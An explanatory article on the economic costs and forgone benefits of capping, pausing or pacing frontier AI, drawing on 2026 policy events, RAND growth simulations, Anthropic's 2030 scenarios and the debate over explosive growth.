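# Economic costs and forgone benefits of global limits on frontier AI

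## What a limit on frontier AI would stop, and how its cost is counted

A global limit on frontier AI is an international rule restricting how capable new AI models may become, or how fast developers may improve them. Frontier models are general AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Supporters want a limit because it might lower catastrophic risk, the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. The economic cost includes the benefits stronger models would have brought in the meantime, such as faster growth and new medicines, and some of the value of the data centers and chips that companies bought to train them. The forgone benefit is the difference between what would have happened without the limit and what happens with it.

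### Cap, pause and pacing

Training produces a model, and inference runs it for users. Most proposed limits restrict training but not inference, so they would not switch off the AI that people already use.

A cap limits the capability of new models, or the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train them. Developers may still train and sell new models below the cap. A pause temporarily halts the training of more capable models, while existing ones stay in use. One strict version, an option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would make companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for any training. *Deconfusing pauses* distinguishes slowing AI to buy time from a long-term moratorium, which aims to prevent the most advanced systems altogether. Because a moratorium has no planned end, its cost can't be counted as the cost of a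 delay.

Pacing slows improvement in frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would set risk thresholds for automated AI research and push any company that crossed one to shift compute and staff toward inference, new applications and safety work. Capabilities might still improve much faster under that scheme than they do today. The forgone benefit of pacing is therefore the difference between this progress and the even faster progress that would happen without it, and people might not notice a slowdown.

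A good deal of development would continue even under a pause, and *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists some of it. Teams could still fine-tune finished models by training them a little further; Guthmann suggests allowing perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year. They could improve the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Firms could reorganize their work around AI, and data centers could run the same models more cheaply. Guthmann asked how much growth the world would lose over one year, five years or longer if all this went on and only frontier training stopped, but had not found a good answer.

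### Why the question became live in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Its text, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, calls for government involvement on the grounds that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

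Amodei went further on September 12 and called for slower progress now, arguing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in public, and investors first reacted in share trading the following Monday. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits on AI building its own successors, but called an outright stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

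President Trump's objections were largely economic. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On social media he argued that China would gain most from a slowdown and told Americans not to kill the "Golden Goose", a name for AI data centers (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*). The administration was not hostile to all oversight. On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as formalizing self-regulation. It calls for outside evaluators and mentions future laws only vaguely. Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according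 to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

### Four kinds of cost

Estimates of a limit's cost often mix up delayed output, delayed advances in health and science, losses on existing investment, and transfers. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the limit, so measuring any of these requires an assumption about it, called a counterfactual.

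Delayed output is the production the world forgoes because stronger models arrive later. Estimating it means comparing two growth paths, one with the limit and one without. Existing models would keep spreading through the economy during a pause, so an estimate that assumes no AI under the limit overstates the loss by including benefits the pause wouldn't stop.

Delays in health and science harm people for whom a discovery comes too late. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, and a delay in medical progress would put more families in that position. Measuring this harm requires estimating when a treatment would have reached patients without the limit, which depends on clinical trials and regulators as well as on AI. Output figures leave out most of the harm, since an extra decade of life for a retired person adds little to production. Economists instead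 use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

Companies have also spent heavily on data centers, chips and power supply because they expected to train ever larger models. Under a limit, some of this could become a stranded asset, an investment that loses much of its value before the end of its planned life. The size of the loss depends on what the investment would have earned without the limit and what it can earn from inference instead. Adding the fall in asset values to the lost output would count some of the loss twice, because a data center's market value is mostly an estimate of its future earnings, and those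 earnings are part of the output that the first kind of cost already covers.

Transfers are gains and losses that cancel out across the world. A developer that planned to sell a much stronger model loses revenue under a pause, and a competitor with a slightly weaker model may pick up those customers. The same can happen between countries, which is the core of Trump's point about China. If only American companies had to slow down, sales might move to Chinese ones. The loss to the United States would be real, and possibly strategic, but the world as a whole would lose less. People disagree about the counterfactual, which is how the rivals would have behaved. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing.

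### The delay formula

The simplest estimate of delayed output needs only two growth rates and the length of the delay. Say world output, now *Y*, would grow at a rate *g0* under the limit and at a faster rate *g1* with the stronger models. Without a limit, output after *t* years is *Y* × exp(*g1* × *t*). With a delay of *d* years, output grows at *g0* for *d* years and at *g1* for the remaining *t* − *d*. Divide the second path by the first and *t* drops out:

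output with the delay ÷ output without it = exp(−(*g1* − *g0*) × *d*)

Growth returns to its full rate once the limit ends, but it starts from a lower base, so the delay leaves output lower by a fixed percentage in every later year.

If growth is 2 percent under the limit and 5 percent without it, a one-year delay multiplies output by exp(−0.03), or about 0.970, leaving it 3 percent lower. These round numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. With world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, the loss is about $3.5 trillion a year at today's scale, and it grows with the economy.

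The same formula gives a rough cost estimate for other limits. Running at half speed for two years costs about as much as stopping for one. Amodei's November plan, as AIAIAI.FYI summarized it, includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one. A single 90-day delay would lower later output by about 0.7 percent, but four such delays, one per model generation, would add up to about a year unless companies used the waits productively. A cap has no fixed *d*, but if it held growth at 2 percent for ten years, output would be 26 percent lower at the end than without the cap.

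Turning a permanent loss into one number takes a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses are marked down. At 5 percent, $100 due in a year is worth about $95 now, and $95 is its present value. The present value of a whole stream is the sum of such marked-down amounts. In the worked example the yearly loss grows by 5 percent a year, so the total comes to roughly $3.5 trillion divided by the difference between the discount rate and 5 percent. An exact calculation, including the smaller losses during the year of delay itself, gives:

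| Discount rate | Present value of the loss from a one-year delay |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $69 trillion |
| 7% | $176 trillion |
| 6% | $353 trillion |
| 5.5% | $708 trillion |
| 5% or less | no finite sum |

In the last row, the annual loss grows by at least the discount rate each year, so the discounted total rises without limit as more years are counted. At a 3 percent discount rate, the first 30 years contribute about $144 trillion and the first 100 about $1,100 trillion.

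The calculation gives a one-year delay an infinite cost only because it assumes that 5 percent growth lasts forever. If AI instead gives the world 20 years of fast growth, after which growth falls back to 2 percent, the loss is about $88 trillion at the same 3 percent discount rate. The delayed world starts and finishes its fast years one year late, and from then on the two paths are identical. The cost is smaller still if AI has only a level effect, a lasting change in the size of output but not in its growth rate. A one-off gain of 10 percent that arrives a year late causes a single loss of about $12 trillion. Whether AI raises the growth rate, and for how long, can therefore matter more to the cost than the length of the pause.

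The formula also assumes that the delayed world never catches up. It might, if algorithms and hardware kept improving during the pause. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) considers a ban on large training runs that would allow such improvements, and warns that lifting it could bring "extraordinarily fast progress". In the worked example, a single year of 8 percent growth after the pause would close the whole gap, and the total loss would be under $4 trillion instead of $3.5 trillion every year. Catch-up is less likely if the limit also stops chip production and research, or if investors stop building. A rebound that recovers the lost output would also use up some of the extra time that the pause was meant to provide.

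### Hazard rates, state risk and step risk

Weighing these losses against safety requires a model of how danger builds up over time. Such models are usually built on a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The AI Futures Project gives an existential risk of less than 1 percent per month as an example of a possible legal limit. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or 88.6 percent, so the yearly risk is 11.4 percent. For comparison, the group cites the US aviation regulator's ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is a yearly risk of 3 in a million.

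The effect of a delay on total risk depends on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up with time spent at a capability level. If models like today's carried a 0.1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe, two years at that level would add up to 2.4 percent. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, regardless of how long the advance is delayed. If each step carried a 2 percent risk, three steps would carry a combined risk of 5.9 percent, and postponing them would not change that unless people used the time to make them safer. If safety work during a two-year pause halved the risk of each step, the combined risk would fall to 3.0 percent. The pause would then remove 2.9 percentage points of step risk and add 2.4 of state risk, so two years of forgone growth would reduce total risk by only half a point.

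## RAND's estimate of the growth lost by keeping AI to assistive tools

The delay formula takes its two growth rates as given. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the US research organization RAND, uses a growth model to produce them. It compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents work on their own at least as well as people do and can copy themselves. The difference in output is the forgone benefit of a ban on autonomous AI that lasts until 2045. Such a ban is stricter than a pause because it would also cover the agents that companies already use. Sytsma treats the two worlds as outer bounds between which actual growth could fall.

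### How AI enters the model

In both worlds, output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* (buildings and machines), technology *A* and labor. Human workers *L* supply all the labor in Tool World:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

In Agent World *N* AI agents join them, and each agent does the work of *ω* people:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ω* × *N*))^0.65

If agents suddenly doubled the labor supply, output would immediately rise by 57 percent. It would then reach twice its original level as investment built up the capital for the new workers to use. In Tool World, labor can grow only with the population, at 0.7 percent a year in 2025 and 0.5 percent in 2045.

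The number of agents depends on hardware. Each year the economy spends a share of its output on compute, and the price of compute falls 15 percent. Each unit of compute supports a fixed number of agents until a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, when the number per unit starts to rise as compute gets cheaper. Sytsma uses this rise to represent agents that build or improve other agents.

Technology improves through research. Its growth rate rises with research effort *R* and falls as knowledge accumulates, because new ideas get harder to find:

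growth rate of *A* = *λ* × *R* ÷ *A*^0.45

Sytsma sets *λ* so that technology grows by 0.9 percent in 2025. In Tool World, AI multiplies the work of human researchers. If tools make each researcher 50 percent more productive, 1,000 researchers do the work of 1,500. In Agent World, AI systems do research themselves, and companies can add more of them by buying hardware. Better technology raises output, which funds more compute and therefore more agents.

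In this model, AI tools help only researchers, so Tool World's output doesn't change if a tool lets an accountant finish a job in half the time. This large omission helps explain why Tool World is only 3 percent richer in 2045 than a world with no AI. Including the gains to other workers would reduce the estimated loss from the ban.

### Which inputs rest on evidence

Sytsma grades the inputs by the strength of the evidence behind them. Where the table gives a range, each simulation draws its own value.

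| Input | Value or range | Sytsma's grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent on physical capital | 0.35 | Well-established |
| Saving rate | 20–30% of output | Well-established |
| Yearly fall in the price of compute | 15% | Moderately grounded |
| How fast ideas get harder to find | 0.45 | Moderately grounded |
| Boost from AI tools to a human researcher | 10–90% | Weakly grounded |
| Investment in compute | 0.3–10% of output | Weakly grounded |
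| Work of one agent, in human workers | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
| Research of one agent, in human researchers | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of compute | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper compute | 0.1–1.0 | Pure speculation |
| Change in the difficulty of ideas as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

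There is good evidence on the ordinary economy but very little on the AI part. Sytsma found that changing the value in the last row by just 0.01 changes the growth gap between the two scenarios by nearly one percentage point, and by up to three points near the ends of the range.

### What the simulations produced

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, with a different random combination of inputs each time.

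| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World on average and 2.6 points faster in the median run. Its output in 2045 is on average 3.55 times Tool World's.

The average ratio of 3.55 is well above that of a typical run. After 20 years, an economy growing 5.8 percent a year would be about 2.1 times as large as one growing 2.0 percent a year. At the median rate of 4.6 percent, it would be only about 1.65 times as large. The average is higher because in a few runs output ends several orders of magnitude above Tool World's. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1.0 to the average of a thousand runs.

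In 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to inefficient agents and too little compute. Another possible reason is that the research equations give human researchers the boost from AI tools only in Tool World, so an Agent World with very few agents can end up doing less research.

Most of the gains also come late. In most runs, the two economies take 10 to 15 years to clearly diverge. Agents add little to growth when they make up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they make up more than 90 percent, the gap in annual growth exceeds 25 percentage points by 2045.

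### How much labor a unit of compute yields

Of the inputs Sytsma tested, the number of agents per unit of compute best predicted the growth gap. The compute investment rate and the agents' research productivity were also important.

Sytsma bases the range for agents per unit of compute on how much calculation the human brain does. He measures compute in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion calculations a second. An agent that needed as much calculation as a brain and worked a US government employee's hours would use about 87 petaFLOP-days a year. For the top of the range, Sytsma assumes that an agent uses 100 a year, and for the bottom, a thousand times as many.

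Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a much higher estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the amount of text that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day with how much a person reads, thinks and writes in a working day, and with how much text the model needed for software tasks of known length. It estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Sytsma's range, applied to the same hardware, gives between about 400 and 400,000. On this evidence, Sytsma's most important input may be far too low, which would make the ban more expensive. But Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do, whereas Sytsma's agents must be able to replace people in every job.

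Investment in compute is easier to check because the spending has begun. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, put US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of that is for AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the planned US expansion would cost about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger boom relative to the economy than the railroads or electrification. About two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus is computing equipment, so hardware would cost roughly 2.4 percent of GDP a year. The midpoint of Sytsma's range is about 5 percent, so if the draws were spread evenly, average hardware spending in the simulations was about twice the planned level.

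### Electricity, ideas and safety

The model has no explicit limit on electricity. Sytsma argues that the input ranges roughly allow for such constraints, but some runs end with thousands of times more agents than human workers. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post by an energy engineer who is new to AI hardware, estimates that a billion worker-equivalents would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, around 15 percent of the world's electricity consumption. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects in its central case that all data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025.

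A billion agents by 2045 looks possible on those numbers. A thousand agents for every human worker would need more than 600 times the world's current electricity, unless efficiency improved enormously. That could happen, since the IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although users have also moved to tasks that need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query. Any physical limit would first affect the runs with the most agents, and the 3.55 average depends heavily on those runs.

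The figure for how fast ideas get harder to find deserves more suspicion than its "moderately grounded" label suggests. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, whom Sytsma cites for the 0.45, estimated 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, and in the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) they got 2.5 and 2.6 using other measures of researchers' pay. Part of the difference is a matter of definition, since Sytsma's technology term multiplies labor alone and theirs multiplies all of output. Converting for that brings 2.5 down to about 1.6, still more than three times Sytsma's figure. (Read literally, the equation that Sytsma prints implies 0.55, which changes little.)

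If agents made research effort ten times as large, technology would at first grow by 9 percent a year instead of 0.9. Growth would then slow as further advances became harder to make. By the time technology had doubled, growth would have fallen to 6.6 percent with Sytsma's value of 0.45 for this effect, and to about 3 percent with a value of 1.6. With the higher value, Agent World would still gain from having more workers, but much less from having more researchers.

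To estimate an upper bound on the gains, Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, can replace people in any job, and enter the economy without causing mass unemployment or a political backlash. Some studies Sytsma cites find that current AI complements human workers. If that remained true, the size of the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a later primer, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took time to have their full effect on the economy.

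The safety assumption matters most for judging a limit, because supporters of limits doubt it. If autonomous AI would sometimes have failed or done serious damage, the expected growth lost to a ban is smaller than in the simulations.

### The price of a ban until 2045

Sytsma calculates how much Tool World's safety, or any other advantage missing from the output figures, would have to be worth in money to make up for the lost growth. The calculation adds up each world's output through 2045, discounted at 8 percent, and compares the totals for planners with different attitudes to risk.

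A planner who is barely averse to risk would need Tool World to be worth 23 percent more than its output alone. A very cautious planner would need 10 percent, because that planner gives less weight to the rare runs with enormous growth. Twenty years of Tool World output have a present value of about 12 times 2025 GDP, so the required compensation equals 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP. Sytsma puts the lower figure at about $32 trillion for the United States and calls the threshold relatively modest, given that a catastrophe could cost far more.

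The sum is small for an economy that ends up 3.55 times larger, partly because the estimate discounts future output at 8 percent a year. At that rate, $100 of output in 2045 is worth $21 today, compared with $55 at 3 percent. The estimate also stops counting in 2045, when the gap is widest. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue forever, and the required compensation rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP.

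### The price of a year's delay

Sytsma's closest measure of the cost of a pause is the value of takeoff happening one year earlier, in multiples of 2025 GDP. The last column below applies the same calculation to an economy that grows at a steady 2 percent with no agents.

| Discount rate | Median run | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Steady 2% growth, no agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
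| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.27 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.15 |

At 8 percent, the median loss for each month is about 5 percent of annual GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. In one run in twenty, the loss for a year is nearly four times annual GDP or more.

Sytsma's method shifts the whole output path by a year, so its result includes growth from a larger population and from human research, which a limit on AI would not stop. The last column removes that growth, leaving about 0.4 years of GDP in the median run, or roughly $0.9 trillion a month for the United States. If the whole world resembled the advanced economies in the model, a year's delay would cost about $48 trillion. The delay formula gives a similar loss of about 0.35 years of GDP for a one-year delay, using Sytsma's median growth rates of 4.6 and 2.0 percent and counting losses only through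 2045.

Even 0.4 may be too high, because Sytsma did not rerun the model with a later takeoff. In the example takeoff formula, the number of agents per unit of compute depends on the current price of compute, not on how long ago the takeoff began. An economy that took off a year late would immediately have as many agents per unit of compute as one that had taken off on time. It would have lost one year of extra agents and whatever they would have built and discovered. That year would come early, when agents are few, so rerunning the model would probably show a loss well below 0.4. If the limit also stopped the construction of chips and data centers, the economy would catch up less, and moving the whole path by a year would be more accurate.

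Sytsma also divides the cautious planner's 1.2 years of GDP by the cost of delay, 5 percent of annual GDP per month, and gets 24 months, so safety measures that caused a longer delay would cost more than the threshold for choosing Tool World. But a two-year delay can't cost as much as two decades without autonomous AI. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 1.2 years is for a very cautious planner, while the 5 percent comes from the median run and includes ordinary growth. When both are measured at steady median growth rates and an 8 percent discount rate, the ban costs about 2.7 years of GDP through 2045, and a one-year delay costs about an eighth of that.

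## Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 and the dispute over double-digit growth

Sytsma's results depend heavily on how many AI agents the world can run, which nobody knows. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from how much of today's work AI can do and how often people use it, which are easier to measure. The paper models the United States up to 2030 and compares three AI scenarios with an economy that grows 2 percent a year without AI. It assigns no probabilities to them.

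The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in large forecasts. The paper's starting estimate of what AI can do comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The authors say the views are theirs and not necessarily the company's. Several outside economists commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu and Ben Moll, who both expect less from AI than Anthropic's leaders do. The companion web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists criticisms that are still open. Some reviewers saw the most extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest one understated what is already visible in the data.

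### From tasks to output, wages and jobs

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. In their model, AI affects only tasks in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of US workers. Each scenario sets four variables: capability (the share of the economy's tasks AI can affect), adoption (how much of that work people do with AI), productivity (the gain from each use) and autonomy (how much of the work AI does alone).

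In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of all tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI has a part in 12 percent of everything the economy does. Each time, it makes the work 57 percent more productive, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Labor accounts for 60 percent of income, so for the economy as a whole:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Productivity rises by about 3 percent, but output rises by 8.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. When AI takes over a task, firms need computers instead of staff, and the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI.

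AI's autonomy affects who receives the income from a task. Workers keep the pay if AI helps them, but it goes to the owners of capital if AI does the task alone. Displaced workers then look for jobs elsewhere, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician. Wages in cognitive jobs also fall slowly, so firms lay people off instead of keeping them on at lower pay. With fully flexible wages, the most extreme scenario has hardly any extra unemployment, but cognitive wages drop by 42 percent.

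### The three scenarios

| US economy at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
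| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. The total pay of cognitive workers is 31 percent lower, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher. A limit that prevented this scenario would therefore protect many office workers, but at a high cost to investors, electricians and nurses. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers would make up their loss and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off, though they note that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

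The results are sensitive to how easily the economy can add capital. Anthropic's scenarios assume that investors supply 3 percent more capital when the price of renting it rises by 1 percent. If they supplied only 1 percent more, output would be 6.4 percent higher than without AI in the substantial scenario and 21.3 percent higher in the extreme one. If they supplied as much as was needed at an unchanged price, the gains would be 10.0 and 43.3 percent. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore reduce the cost of a pause, because the stronger models would have added less to output.

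In Anthropic's scenarios, AI adds surprisingly little through research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The share of GDP spent on research doesn't change, so AI raises research spending only by the same percentage as output. The authors also take their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find from Bloom and colleagues, and it is about four times Sytsma's in comparable units. They call the result a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. More than one reviewer thought they were underestimating AI's effect on technological progress.

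### Moving the scenarios back a year

Growth over the final year shows where each scenario stood a year earlier. At the start of 2029, output was about 1.2, 4.7 and 15.8 percent above the no-AI path. If everything AI contributes came a year late, those would be the figures for 2030 instead. In 2025 prices:

| US output at the start of 2030, per year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
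| On time | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| One year late | $34.0 trillion | $35.1 trillion | $38.8 trillion |
| Loss | $0.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $5.6 trillion |
| Loss as a share of output | 0.4% | 3.3% | 12.5% |

This calculation uses the delay formula again, with the final year's growth as *g1* and 2 percent as *g0*. The loss would be much smaller if measured in 2027, because the scenarios have barely diverged by then.

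A pause that left existing models in use would cost less than this, because offices could keep learning to use the AI they already had, whereas the calculation delays adoption along with capability. If capability and the gain per task fall a year behind but adoption stays on schedule, the paper's simplified equations give a loss a little under half as large in the substantial and extreme scenarios, and less than two-fifths as large in the modest one. The actual reduction in the loss is uncertain, since people may adopt AI more slowly if it stops improving.

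### The case against double-digit growth

Only the extreme scenario matches the growth that many people in the AI industry predict. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but they have doubts about the rest of the economy.

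They recommend asking how rich people will be before asking how fast the economy will grow. For an economy to double in 15 years, it must grow by 4.7 percent a year, which would already be very fast for a rich country. To grow tenfold in that time, it must grow by 16.6 percent a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as large after 30 years.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. Normally, extra machines add less and less output because there are too few people to work with them. That limit disappears if machines can replace the people. But Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth would require five conditions to all hold.

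Double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, which is still far off. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and Korinek and colleagues put AI use in mid-2026 at about a tenth of the work it could affect. Much physical work would also need capable robots, which their scenarios leave out.

Double-digit growth would require people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces, and farming is a discouraging precedent. The economist Benjamin Jones, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, notes that in 2018 a farmer with one combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Yet farming's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent because food became so cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move toward goods and services that people value because a human provided them. Work that machines can't do then holds back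 overall growth. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and find that growth speeds up remarkably slowly even after machines have taken over most tasks.

Someone would also have to buy the output, and firms would have to invest in producing it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output rises by a third while workers' total income hardly changes, so most of the new demand would have to come from investment and spending by the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses.

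The gains would hold in full only if AI-driven cyber incidents did not reduce them. Any damage from these incidents would lower the cost of a limit, as would damage from agents that proved less safe than Sytsma assumes.

The last condition is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent growth with almost none of this, which suggests that Moll and Imas are too strict in requiring all five conditions. But that scenario requires adoption to rise from 10 to 60 percent of the possible work in three and a half years. Growth also couldn't stay that fast for long, because AI would run out of cognitive work to take over.

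Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. The odds imply a 20 percent chance, but they are weak evidence of what either side believes, because Moll would expect to profit at any probability below 20 percent and his opponents at any probability above it.

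### The reply from those who expect 10 to 30 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the best reply in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They accept that bottlenecks exist but point out that these often still allow a large one-time gain in output, which means fast growth if automation happens quickly.

Anthropic's paper assumes that one task is a poor substitute for another (an elasticity of 0.5), which makes bottlenecks severe. Under that assumption, if AI made half of all tasks free and the workers and machines this released moved to the other half, output would rise to 1 ÷ 0.5², or four times its old level. That would be growth of 4.7 percent a year if it took 30 years, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, and almost 15 percent a year if it took ten.

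Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gets similar results from a full simulation with slightly milder bottlenecks. Growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth sustains itself only if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

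In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu notes that growth sped up after both the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Those countries could copy existing technology, so they are an imperfect guide to growth at the frontier, but they do show that an economy can build factories and move workers into new jobs fast enough to grow at that rate.

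Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, which a limit on frontier AI would change. Anthropic writes that its extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement by AI, which Amodei's proposed legislation would slow. Such a rule might have little economic cost in the modest scenario, but in the extreme one it would restrict the main source of growth.

### What economists and forecasters expect

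Survey forecasts of growth are much lower than the AI industry's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

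On average, the economists surveyed saw a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. Even in that case, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent, and the experts as a whole about 4 percent. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop.

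Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Forecasts may also depend on how a survey asks about growth. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Under their model, the answers imply median growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, about twice what the public forecast when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly.

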